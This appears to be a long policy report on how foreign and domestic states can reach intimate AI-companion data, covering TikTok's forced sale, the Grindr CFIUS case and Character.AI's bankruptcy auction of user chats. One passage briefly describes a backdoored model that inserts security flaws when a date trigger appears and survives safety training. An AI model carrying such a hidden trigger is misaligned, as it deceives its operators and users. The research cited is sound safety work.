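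Foreigners therefore depend on the company to defend them, and it may have little reason to spend money on one user in São Paulo. The secret court's review places some limits on the agencies, and the court has sometimes rejected their rules, but its disputes with them have mostly concerned Americans' privacy.

### China's warning about foreign models

China's Ministry of State Security has also warned Chinese citizens about foreign AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially serve mainland China, so developers there often reach ChatGPT and Claude through "relay services", which pass messages to foreign models. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the ministry cautioned on 8 June 2026 that some of these services could leak or sell users' data or send it abroad without authorisation. Some kept the data on their own servers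 without adequate encryption.

The ministry complained mainly about unreliable middlemen and did not base this on any known American order. The ministry also has its own interest, because Chinese officials can read conversations more easily if they stay with Chinese companies. But the risk is real, because someone in Shanghai who confides in ChatGPT through a relay can leave one copy of the conversation with an operator that Chinese officials can order to hand it over, and another with a company that American officials can order to do the same.

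### What OpenAI can hand over and for how long

American officials can order OpenAI's head office or the firms that host its data to hand over chats, so having an Irish subsidiary or servers in Europe doesn't put Europeans' chats beyond their reach. OpenAI can usually comply because it can read the chats it stores. It told the court that it compresses old logs and would have to unpack billions of them to search for a phrase, though the publishers accuse it of misrepresenting what it can search. Having to unpack the logs would hinder a search for everyone who mentioned a particular minister, but not a request that names one account, as warrants normally do.

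These laws give officials access to conversations but do not authorise them to decide what ChatGPT tells its users. A state that wanted to steer people through an American assistant would need some other power or the company's cooperation.

Outsiders learned about the copyright orders immediately because the litigation was public. A user may learn of a secret warrant for their account a year later, and the target of a Section 702 directive will probably never know.

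Deletion is one of the user's few protections, and one judge's order suspended it for hundreds of millions of people. In November 2025 OpenAI said its long-term plans included letting users encrypt their messages so that even the company could not read them, which would leave it much less to hand over. Political protections can also change, since Congress may renew Section 702 before March. If it does not, the agencies can still keep and read chats they have already collected, within the time limits in their own rules.

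## TikTok in the United States: the forced sale

American officials can obtain foreigners' chats through American companies. In 2024 Congress tried to stop China from getting Americans' data in a similar way, through TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. It gave ByteDance until January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business, or app stores and hosting firms would have to drop the app. A forced sale is supposed to remove the foreign parent, which stays in place when data is stored locally, as TikTok does in Europe. The sale went through a year late, and ByteDance kept a 19.9 per cent stake.

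### What the statute requires

President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on 24 April 2024. The act, in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118-50* (2024), bars app stores and hosting companies in the United States from distributing, maintaining or updating an app that a foreign adversary controls. It puts no duty on users and does not require internet providers to block anything. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each American user, or $850 billion for an app with 170 million of them.

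The adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as controlled by an adversary if it has its headquarters, main place of business or legal registration in one of these countries. It also counts if people or companies based there together own at least 20 per cent of it, directly or indirectly, or if it is subject to their direction or control.

Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the Act, so the ban applied to them automatically. The president can add another company's apps if an adversary controls the company, the company runs a large enough service on which users share content, and the president finds that it significantly threatens national security. He must publish a notice and send Congress a report at least 30 days before his decision. The ban starts 270 days after the decision.

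An app avoids the ban through a "qualified divestiture". The president must determine, after consulting government agencies, that the sale ends the adversary's control and rules out "any operational relationship" between the American business and its former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. The president could extend TikTok's deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place.

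### Project Texas and the problem of checking

In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American TikTok assets. ByteDance sued, and in 2021 the court paused the case so that the Biden administration could look for an alternative to a sale.

ByteDance proposed Project Texas, on which TikTok says it spent about $2 billion. It set up a subsidiary to control Americans' data and moved new data to servers run by Oracle, a cloud company based in Texas. In August 2022 it offered a draft national security agreement that would have made the arrangement binding. The government would have approved the subsidiary's directors, Oracle would have inspected the source code, and officials could have suspended TikTok in the United States for certain breaches.

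The government decided that the draft agreement was not enough because it still let some data go to ByteDance, whose engineers in China would have continued to develop the algorithm. The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) records the government's claim that ByteDance had refused to stop sending Americans' data to China to train the algorithm.

The government also thought it could not tell whether ByteDance was keeping its promises. A Justice Department official told the appeals court that the source code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them. By then ByteDance's engineers would have changed much of the code. A reviewer who found something suspicious might not be able to tell a deliberate back door from a mistake. In January 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that managers in the Texas operation sometimes told staff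 to share data with ByteDance colleagues outside the official channels.

The alternative to a forced sale was to monitor the data leaving the country. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that this might require the government to monitor Americans' data, which could raise constitutional problems. The difficulty would be worse with an AI companion, because inspectors might have to read private conversations to check that nobody in China had access to them.

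### What the Supreme Court decided

TikTok argued that the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An appeals court disagreed in December 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that decision on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline, with no justice dissenting.

American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that target what people say, and few laws survive it. A law that restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its message faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires that it serve an important government interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the TikTok law. It then chose intermediate scrutiny because the government's aim of keeping Americans' data from China did not depend on the content of TikTok's videos.

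The Supreme Court upheld the law because of the data TikTok could collect on about 170 million Americans. This included their ages, locations and private messages, along with the names, job titles and notes in their phone contacts. The government feared that China would use such information to track federal employees and build dossiers for blackmail. TikTok answered that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The justices deferred to Congress's prediction and did not require proof that China had ever obtained the data through ByteDance. They also held that Congress did not have to choose the least restrictive remedy, so the law stood even though TikTok had drafted a security agreement as an alternative to a sale.

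The government also argued that China could secretly alter what Americans saw on TikTok. The appeals court had accepted this, but the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the argument could justify the Act, because Congress would have passed the Act because of its concerns about data collection alone. A president who wanted to remove an AI companion only because it might influence its users therefore could not rely on this ruling.

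Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the First Amendment plainly applied. Gorsuch doubted that the Act was neutral about content and was glad that the Court had not endorsed the manipulation argument. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. He still voted to uphold the Act because he considered the threat to Americans' data serious enough, but he did not know whether the Act would work, since an adversary might replace one lost app with another.

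The Court stressed TikTok's scale and limited its ruling to TikTok. An AI companion with three million American users would hold data on far fewer people, though more intimate data about each, and a court would have to weigh those differences anew.

### A year without enforcement

TikTok shut down in the United States on the evening of 18 January and came back the next day, according to Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the Act for 75 days. Four more orders extended the delay to January 2026. The Act required a certification for even one extension, and Trump did not make it.

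Apple, Google and Oracle risked enormous penalties by continuing to serve TikTok, so Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in letters that the government would not pursue them. The letters became public through a freedom of information request. Rozenshtein argues that they rest on a theory that lets a president set aside Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever he finds them inconvenient (*The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, 2025).

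China also had a say in the sale. In August 2020 it had placed export controls on recommendation technology like TikTok's, so ByteDance needed official approval to sell its algorithm. Brookings' *TikTok may not be Chinese-owned anymore* (2025) cites news reports that President Xi Jinping directly approved the deal. The deal reportedly valued the American business at about $14 billion.

### The joint venture

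TikTok signed the agreement in December 2025, and the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, each own 15 per cent. ByteDance owns 19.9 per cent. Other investors, some with ties to existing ByteDance shareholders, own the remaining 35.1 per cent.

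ByteDance's stake is just below the Act's limit of 20 per cent. The Act adds together the holdings of all owners based in adversary countries, so if a Chinese investor bought another 0.1 per cent, the venture would again count as Chinese-controlled.

According to a memo by the House Republican Policy Committee, the venture controls the algorithm, the moderation of videos and the code, and Oracle stores sensitive American data in its cloud. The venture is retraining ByteDance's algorithm on American users' data rather than building a new one. Reuters reported in September 2025 that ByteDance would keep TikTok's American business operations while giving up control of data, content and the algorithm. According to TikTok's announcement of the venture, TikTok's global business kept advertising, online shopping and the links between the American app and the rest of TikTok.

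The app stayed the same for Americans, but the venture's new privacy policy allowed it to collect their precise location and what they typed into TikTok's AI tools. Brookings notes that the United States has no comprehensive privacy law to limit what the new owners do with such data. American investigators can also obtain this data without going through a foreign parent company.

### Whether the ties to ByteDance remain

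The Act forbids any operational relationship with the former owner, so critics ask how ByteDance can keep a stake and a large part of the business. Feiner (2026) reported in *Congress doesn't seem to know if the TikTok deal complies* that lawmakers who had passed the Act could not tell whether the deal met its terms.

Since 2022, a separate law has banned TikTok from federal employees' work devices if ByteDance, or an entity it owns, develops or provides the app. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (July 2026) that this ban no longer applied. It reasoned that "owned" means holding a controlling stake, just as people call Mark Zuckerberg the owner of Meta but don't call every shareholder an owner. It also reasoned that ByteDance no longer develops the American app, because the venture is retraining the algorithm.

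Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocks this reading of "owned". The reading is defensible, since the 2024 Act also treats a stake below 20 per cent as too small to amount to control on its own. The evidence about what ByteDance does is weaker, because the lawyers relied on a letter from the venture's own general counsel for the venture's independence and the retraining. Retraining also changes what an algorithm recommends without necessarily replacing the code that ByteDance wrote around it. In August 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, lifted the ban on government devices.

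A court may still examine the deal. In March 2026 two investors in TikTok's competitors filed *Tan v. Trump* (2026) in the federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that can hear challenges under the Act. A former TikTok employee asked to join them under the name John Doe. They allege that a deep operational relationship with ByteDance continues, letting it take Americans' data and push propaganda. The government said it would ask the court to dismiss the case. The Act allows 90 days to challenge a decision. The investors sued 161 days after Trump's order approving the plan but 42 days after the deal closed, so the court may have to decide which date counts. It does not appear to have ruled.

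### Which companions the Act could reach

No president appears to have used the Act's power to add other companies, but Talkie illustrates how it could apply. MiniMax, which has its headquarters in Shanghai, owns Talkie's Singaporean seller, SUBSUP. The Act therefore treats both companies as under Chinese control.

The company must also run a service that lets users create accounts to generate, share and view content. At least one user must be able to publish content that others can see, and at least one must be able to view what others have made. The service must have had more than a million monthly users in at least two of the three months before the president's decision. The penalties are based only on American users, but this threshold has no such limit, so Talkie's 11 million users worldwide appear to be enough.

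A private companion does not meet the sharing test, because a user who talks only to her own chatbot neither publishes anything nor sees what others write. Talkie probably meets it even if the chats stay private, because its users write characters, with portraits and backstories, that strangers can chat with. This distinction makes sense for a law about social media but very little sense for one about intimate data, since the private app may hold the more revealing record.

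The gap may be smaller than it looks, because these tests apply to the company, not to each app. If a Chinese company runs one large sharing service, the president could apparently ban its private AI companion as well.

| Companion | Could the Act reach it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Any companion that ByteDance runs | Yes, automatically | Congress named ByteDance, so sharing and user numbers are irrelevant |
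| Talkie | Yes, if the president acts | Users publish characters, and it has over a million users |
| A private companion whose Chinese owner runs nothing else | Probably not | Users cannot see each other's content |
| A private companion whose Chinese owner also runs a large sharing app | Probably, if the president acts | The sharing test applies to the company |
| An American-owned companion that sends its chats to a model in China | Probably not | The test is who controls the company, not where the text goes |

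TikTok told the Supreme Court that apps without shared content could collect just as much data, so excluding them from the law cast doubt on the government's motives. The Court replied that Congress need not address every part of a problem at once. Congress could extend the law to services that store intimate conversations by dropping the sharing requirement for them.

An owner could also avoid the Act by changing its product. The sharing test depends on what a service currently allows, so MiniMax could try to escape by switching off user-made characters before the president decided, although Talkie would lose much of its appeal. The ban on hosting applies only inside the United States, so a companion's website could stay open to Americans if its servers were abroad, much as DeepSeek's website stayed open to Italians.

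### Why memory makes a sale harder

A company that sells a database can keep a copy. The 2024 Act does not require the former owner to delete data it already holds, whereas Trump's 2020 order required ByteDance to give up data obtained from American users and certify that it had destroyed every copy. The order approving the joint venture amended the 2020 order, and ByteDance does not appear to have published that certification.

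Old copies of user data matter more for a companion than for a video app. A list of the videos someone watched in 2023 becomes less informative about them each year. If the woman who stopped taking her tablets had told a Chinese-owned companion about it in 2023, an official could still use it against her after the sale. Under the Act's general power, the owner could also have about 13 months to copy everything, counting 30 days for the report to Congress, 270 days before the ban and a 90-day extension.

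The buyer receives the whole record. It could run a video app without the old viewing history, because the algorithm would relearn a user's tastes from what she watched next. But a companion that had forgotten Mark would be worth much less to her, so a buyer has a strong commercial reason to insist on the full memory. After the sale, a different company would hold what she had confided. The same will happen to Character.AI's users if a bankruptcy court approves the sale of their chats.

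Before a ban takes effect, the Act requires the owner to give any American user who asks a machine-readable copy of all the data it holds about their account. For an AI companion, that would include transcripts and probably the profile derived from them. Users could then take the memory to a service of their choice, but the Act does not let them stop the buyer from receiving its own copy.

The buyer also needs a model. If it keeps sending messages to the seller's model, the seller still reads them and can steer the user, which is the kind of relationship the Act forbids. The buyer could run a copy on its own servers, but the model might contain hidden instructions. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.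 The buyer could instead replace the model. It would then know more about what it was running, but users might feel that their companion had become someone else, as many Replika users did in 2023.

### Who can still be ordered after the sale

A complete sale would end the direct power of the former owner's state over the company that runs the service, but TikTok's sale was only partial. Chinese officials can still give orders to ByteDance, which has a stake in the venture and retains TikTok's American business operations. They can also pressure individuals. John Doe asked for anonymity because he has close family in China and fears that the authorities there would punish them. Officials could use the same threat to demand a user's chats from an employee of any American buyer. A sale to a company from a third country would also involve another state, though MGX's 15 per cent stake alone gives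 Abu Dhabi no power to demand data from the venture.

ByteDance can hand over whatever it kept from before January 2026 and whatever reaches it through advertising and shopping. If Oracle's controls work as described, it should not be able to obtain new private messages. Nearly everything of value in an AI companion's data is in the messages, so the same protection would be a large gain for future conversations.

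Outsiders have few ways to check. The attorney general represents the government under the agreement with the venture and is the only one who can enforce the Act, but attorneys general declined to enforce it for a year. Doe's allegations reached the court because a former employee chose to speak. Neither the venture nor the government appears to have published an independent audit of the data that still goes to ByteDance.

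A sale is harder to reverse than a voluntary scheme like Project Clover, because ByteDance would have to buy its business back and the ban could return. But the president decides whether a sale qualifies, and he can apparently leave the ban unenforced unless someone with a right to sue persuades a court to intervene. The memory can also stay on the servers when the owners change. If the Washington court rejects the deal, TikTok would again need a buyer, and that buyer would inherit everything the joint venture had collected.

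## Grindr: foreign investment review of an app with intimate data

In 2020 the American government made a Chinese company sell Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual, transgender and queer people. It acted through CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies, using powers it had held for decades. Congress later needed a new law to make ByteDance, another Chinese company, sell TikTok's American business. Grindr is not an AI companion, but its database held private messages and the HIV status of users who provided it, so the case is a close precedent for a foreign company buying an AI companion.

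### Kunlun buys Grindr and has to sell it

Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese games company, bought about 60 per cent of Grindr for $93 million in January 2016 and the rest for $152 million in January 2018. According to PE Insights, it submitted neither purchase to CFIUS. No law required it to. The committee was already worried about personal data. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2019), the Chinese group Fosun gave up Wright & Co, which insured American government employees, after CFIUS scrutiny in 2016. The committee also stopped Ant Financial from buying the money transfer company MoneyGram in 2018.

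Once it owned all of Grindr, Kunlun moved more of the engineering work to Beijing. Eight former employees told Reuters that some engineers there had access to Americans' messages and HIV status, according to Boing Boing's *The Chinese company that bought Grindr wasn't supposed to let Chinese engineers* (2019). Engadget's *Grindr's owner gave staff access to sensitive user data* (2019) reports that the access lasted several months, that there was no evidence of misuse, and that CFIUS ordered Kunlun to restrict access to the database.

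Fortune (2019) reported in March that Grindr was up for sale because CFIUS had declared it a national security risk. In May, Grindr's owner, Kunlun, agreed to sell the app by the end of June 2020. Kunlun told investors that until then Grindr would send no sensitive user data to China.

CFIUS did not publish its reasons. The law firm Morrison Foerster thought the likely concerns were that chats and photos could be used to blackmail people with security clearances, and that China's National Intelligence Law could compel Kunlun to hand over that data. Reuters, as quoted by Boing Boing, described the committee as assuming that Chinese intelligence agencies could get a Chinese company's information by legal or political means. The committee therefore did not have to settle the dispute among lawyers about what Article 7 of the intelligence law requires, or show that anyone had taken the data.

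Kunlun sold Grindr to San Vicente Acquisition, an American investor group, for $608 million according to RADII's *Chinese Company Sells Grindr for $608 Million Following US Security Concerns*, or $620 million according to the South China Morning Post. Either price is about two and a half times what Kunlun had paid. CFIUS had already demanded the sale by March 2019, though RADII reported that some users of the Chinese social network Weibo accused the United States of waiting until Grindr was profitable, citing its profits in the first nine months of that year.

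CFIUS cleared the buyers in May 2020. Days later, Malay Mail (2020) carried a Reuters investigation that found financial and personal links between the buyers and Kunlun. A close business associate of Kunlun's founder had tried to raise a fund to buy Grindr, and two partners in that fund later joined the winning group. In 2021, Reuters found that the parties had told CFIUS that James Lu, one of the buyers, had no earlier business relationship with Ding'an Fei, a key adviser to the seller. They had told potential investors and Chinese regulators something different, according to GigaLaw's *Contradictory Info Given to Security Panel in Grindr Sale by Chinese Owners*.

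These links do not show that Kunlun kept any control, but they do show how much the committee relied on what the parties told it. CFIUS can reopen a case if it discovers a material misstatement, but there is no public sign that it reopened this one. Grindr listed its shares in New York in 2022 with Lu as chairman.

### How the committee works

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, a committee of nine departments and White House offices. The committee can review any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Since 2020 it has also been able to review smaller investments in companies that hold sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, access to the data or a say in important decisions.

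Most filings are voluntary. Companies must file if a foreign buyer acquires certain export-controlled technologies, or if a buyer at least 49 per cent owned by a foreign government takes at least 25 per cent of a company with sensitive data. A private foreign company that bought an AI companion today, as Kunlun bought Grindr, would usually not have to file.

Companies file because the government will not normally review a cleared deal again, a protection called a "safe harbor". Unfiled deals have no such protection, and when the Treasury wrote the current rules, it rejected a proposal to set a time limit on reviewing completed deals.

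A short filing, called a declaration, gets an answer within 30 days. A full filing, called a notice, starts a 45-day review, which can lead to a 45-day investigation with one possible 15-day extension. If the committee refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide. A notice can therefore take 120 days, or longer if the parties withdraw it and file again. Parties did this with 51 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, according to CFIUS's annual report for that year.

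The committee weighs the buyer's ability and intention to do harm, the weaknesses of the American business, and the consequences if the buyer exploited them. In Grindr's case, these were probably China's power over Kunlun, a database that engineers in Beijing could access, and the blackmail or recruitment of Americans with secrets. The committee could apply the same analysis to an AI companion, and could also ask whether the buyer might use the companion to steer its users, because its statute lets it consider any factor it thinks appropriate.

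If the committee finds a risk, it can negotiate or impose a mitigation agreement. The agreement can limit who sees the data and require the company to report any change in where it stores the data and to appoint a security officer and outside monitors whom the government approves. If no agreement would be enough, the president can block the deal or order the buyer to sell.

In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up four wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. Ralls had bought them without first filing for foreign investment review. A federal appeals court later held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence, but courts cannot review the president's judgment that a deal threatens national security.

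Cases rarely reach the president, because parties usually accept conditions or abandon the deal first. The president must announce his decisions, but CFIUS must keep everything else confidential, including whether the parties have filed.

### Whether a chat with a machine counts

The definition of sensitive personal data matters mainly for smaller investments, because CFIUS can review any purchase that gives a foreigner control of an American business. If a Chinese fund bought 8 per cent of a companion company and received a board seat, for example, CFIUS would need to show that the company held sensitive data.

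The Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) defines sensitive personal data. The definition covers data that can identify people, held by a company that aims its products at security agencies or their staff, or that has had such data on more than a million people in the past year. It can also cover data held by a start-up that plans to reach a million people, if the data is an integral part of its main product. The data must fall into one of ten categories, with a separate rule for genetic tests.

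One category is non-public communications, including chat, "between or among users" of a service, if a primary purpose of the service is "to facilitate third-party user communications". Grindr's messages meet both conditions. On an ordinary reading, a conversation with an AI companion meets neither, because only one user takes part and the service exists to let that user talk to software. A lawyer could argue that a service like Talkie, where users write characters for others to chat with, carries communication between users, but a character's author does not see or answer the chats.

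Another category is "data relating to the physical, mental, or psychological health condition of an individual". The entry about the woman who stopped taking her tablets clearly fits, and so would an inference that she was depressed. Her remarks about Mark or her colleagues would not. If about a third of users had health information in memory, as in Dash and colleagues' study, a companion would need about three million users to pass the one-million threshold on health data alone, though an app sold as a kind of therapist would need far fewer. Precise location, voiceprints used for identification and financial data that could reveal hardship also count towards the same threshold.

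So the committee could probably review a foreign investment in a large companion app, but only on the basis of what its users happened to confide. A small app could escape review even if its chats were as revealing as anything on Grindr. The Treasury could fix this by adding conversations with automated systems to the list.

Encrypted data also falls outside the definition unless the American company can decrypt it, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Identifiable data* (2020). This is reasonable, since a foreign investor gains little from a memory that nobody at the company can read.

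### Weak penalties and thin monitoring

*Take the Money and Run* (Floyd 2025), an article in the *Administrative Law Review*, argues that the CFIUS system encourages American owners not to file. Filing risks costly conditions or a blocked sale. Where filing is voluntary, an owner who sells everything without filing keeps the money even if CFIUS later finds a threat, because the rules contain no penalty for that seller. The foreign buyer carries the risk of being forced to sell. The article uses Grindr as an example of a voluntary filing that the parties chose not to make, and proposes making such sellers give up their earnings.

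The argument about sellers is convincing, but the Grindr case suggests that buyers can also face little risk. Kunlun held the app for four years and sold it at a large profit. Taking the seller's earnings would give both sides a reason to file before the buyer could see the data.

The committee is also unlikely to find a deal that nobody filed. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, looked more closely at 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. Many of the thousands were probably harmless, so these numbers do not show how many dangerous deals it missed.

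Its monitoring of existing agreements fell sharply last year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deals filed and reviewed | 325 | 347 |
| Agreements and conditions monitored | 242 | 234 |
| Visits to check compliance | 79 | 40 |
| Fines | 5 | None listed |

The 2024 figures come from Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*, except the number of agreements, which comes from Floyd. The 2025 figures come from the committee's own report. Officials' visits in 2025 covered at most about one agreement in six. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes several of the year's lower figures partly to lapses in government funding, but finds the fall in new mitigation agreements consistent with the Trump administration's aim of speeding up investment. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) also describes tougher review, citing a rise in deals abandoned over national security and four presidential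 decisions in two years.

CFIUS fined T-Mobile US, a subsidiary of Germany's Deutsche Telekom, $60 million for breaking its agreement, including by failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data. Under rules adopted in late 2024, the maximum fine for each breach is $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher, and in some cases more. But a monitor has to notice a breach before CFIUS can fine a company for it. In Grindr's case, the public learned of the engineers' access from former employees.

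### Apps that nobody buys

CFIUS can act only on a transaction involving an American business. In one example from its regulation, a foreign company that provides remote support to customers in the United States but has no office, staff or assets there is not an American business. In another, a foreign company sets up an American subsidiary from scratch, and the committee cannot review this as a takeover because the company has not acquired anything.

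Because MiniMax built Talkie itself, CFIUS has no transaction to review unless MiniMax buys or invests in an American company, however many Americans confide in the app. The same is true of DeepSeek. CFIUS had jurisdiction over TikTok only because ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app with many American users, in 2017 and merged it into TikTok.

This gives Chinese companies an odd incentive to build AI companions rather than buy them. A Chinese company that buys a small American companion app may have to sell it, while one that builds its own faces no investment review, even if it attracts ten times as many Americans. Building a companion is also easier than building a dating app, because a companion works for its first user, while a dating app is useless until other people join.

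The Justice Department now restricts sales and transfers of Americans' bulk data to countries of concern. Fagan, Finstuen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Department of Justice Issues Final Rule to Implement Bulk U.S. Sensitive Personal* that this is partly because officials saw CFIUS's case-by-case review as insufficient. The 2024 law on TikTok can also apply to some foreign apps when no acquisition has taken place, but it probably doesn't cover a private companion app whose owner runs nothing else.

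### Commerce Department powers

The Commerce Department has the broadest existing power to fill the gap. An executive order that President Trump signed in 2019 lets it ban or set conditions on transactions involving technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. The department's rules count using the technology, updating software and hosting an app for download as transactions. In 2024, the department used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. It does not appear to have used the power against an AI companion.

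The department's definition of sensitive personal data, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, repeats CFIUS's wording about messages between users. A companion would again qualify more easily through its health data, but the department's rules also cover internet software more generally.

The emergency powers law behind the order is a bigger obstacle, because it does not let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials" or personal communications that transfer nothing of value. In 2020 federal judges blocked the department's restrictions on TikTok largely because of these exceptions. MiniMax could argue that a character's replies are informational materials too. The department could answer that it was regulating the app's data collection, not its replies, but no court appears to have decided this question for a chatbot.

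### A standing review for companions

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute focused on national security, proposed another solution in July 2026. Its paper *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* recommends that the Federal Trade Commission, which opened an inquiry into AI companions in 2025, share its findings with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The agencies would then assess foreign ownership, access to data and influence over users through a process modelled on Team Telecom.

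Team Telecom is a group of security agencies that advises the Federal Communications Commission on foreign-owned phone and internet companies. It has influence because foreign-owned carriers need the commission's permission to offer certain services, and the agencies can recommend that the commission refuse permission or impose conditions. AI companion companies need no licence, so unless Congress created a licensing requirement, the proposed review could identify a dangerous app but would depend on the Commerce Department or the president to act.

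The inquiry would also be a poor starting point for examining foreign ownership because the seven companies the FTC questioned are all American. FDD separates companions such as Replika from general chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. A review that followed this distinction would leave out a Chinese assistant that many people confide in, unless the review considered how people use it.

Still, a standing review has an advantage over CFIUS. It could examine an app because many Americans use it, and re-examine it when its memory, owner or model supplier changed. An investment review usually examines one deal and then leaves the company alone if it finds no problem.

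### How other governments review investment

European, British and Chinese officials can also stop a foreign purchase. The EU's 2019 regulation on investment screening lets member states consider access to personal data, but leaves the decision to each country. British ministers can examine almost any purchase that may threaten national security, though a companion company would probably fall outside the sectors in which buyers must notify them. China requires foreign investors to file before taking control of important internet services. Its rules also cover businesses that foreigners set up from scratch, which CFIUS cannot review as takeovers. None of these systems would stop someone from downloading a foreign company's app.

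### What the sale did for Grindr's users

The sale ended Kunlun's ownership, so Chinese officials could no longer get new messages simply by ordering Grindr's parent to hand them over. They could still try to pressure individuals, so the undisclosed links between buyers and seller mattered. American officials could order Grindr to hand over data before the sale, and they still can.

Kunlun could also hand over anything its engineers had copied. No public document shows whether they copied the database, or whether anyone checked that Kunlun had deleted what it held. The engineers in Beijing had access for months, and the problem would be worse with an AI companion, whose profiles are small enough to copy in minutes. The committee can keep a buyer away from the data altogether if the parties file before the sale closes, but it can only limit the damage once the buyer has had access.

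Changing the owner also did nothing to protect data that Grindr had already shared. In 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that location data on millions of Grindr users had been on sale through an advertising network since at least 2017. Grindr had cut back what it shared by 2020, but a foreign state could have bought the earlier data without owning any part of the company.

Outsiders learn little from an investment review, because even the existence of a filing is confidential. Grindr users could not have found out from CFIUS that engineers in Beijing had access to their messages, what restrictions Kunlun had accepted, or whether it followed them.

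If another foreign company tried to take over Grindr, the committee could review that deal too, so this protection lasts longer than a company's voluntary promise. But the committee answers to the president, whose priorities can change. It can also loosen or end its agreements, and it ended 23 in 2025.

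## Character.AI: selling the chats in bankruptcy

Grindr's owner sold the app because the government forced it to. The owner of an AI companion may also sell because it has run out of money, and a bankruptcy court can then approve selling users' conversations to whoever makes the best offer. This is happening now to Character.AI, an American service on which people chat with AI characters, many written by other users.

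The winning bidder is an American company backed by a New York investment fund, and nobody has produced evidence that a foreign state or investor is behind it. But a Chinese or Russian company might want to buy the next AI companion company that goes bankrupt. Two American data rules would largely determine whether it could buy the chats, and neither fits AI companions well.

### From the filing to the auction

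On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and faced investigations as well as lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced a sale of its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, so a buyer could take the app without the debts.

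Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's technology. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that the licence covers training and safety code but not user data or finished models. Character.AI still needed a buyer for the app, the characters and the chats.

Character.AI argued that its 163 million users were not creditors, so it planned to notify them of the case through blog posts and links in the app instead of by mail, according to Rijo's *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026). A user who had confided in a character for a year and then deleted the app could easily have missed both.

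In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. Judge Brendan Shannon's court indicated on 30 October that it would overrule objections to the bidding rules and approved the rules on 4 November. The next day the company published a standard contract for bidders. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the contract contained none of the nine conditions.

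Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed in Delaware on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI chose it as the "stalking horse", the opening bidder whose offer others must beat, at a price of $10 million. Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the name of the bidder's financial sponsor confidential, arguing that disclosure could expose the sponsor's investment strategy (Hong, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026). The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that Character.AI name the sponsor, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026).

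Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Immersive Holdings, which offered $22.5 million in cash plus other consideration, will take over if that sale falls through. The winning cash bid comes to about 15 cents for each of Character.AI's 163 million users. An intelligence agency could afford the whole bid many times over, so the price does little to keep a hostile buyer out.

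The court has not yet approved the sale. Shannon is due to hear the arguments on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete the deal around 31 December.

### What the buyer would receive

Character.AI has more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Some users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company linked each chat to a profile, an IP address and other metadata. It also gave risk scores to users it had flagged, so whoever holds the scores can identify the most troubled people without reading their chats.

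The buyer would also get the characters, the AI models and 58 contracts for servers and other infrastructure, so it could steer users as well as read what they had written.

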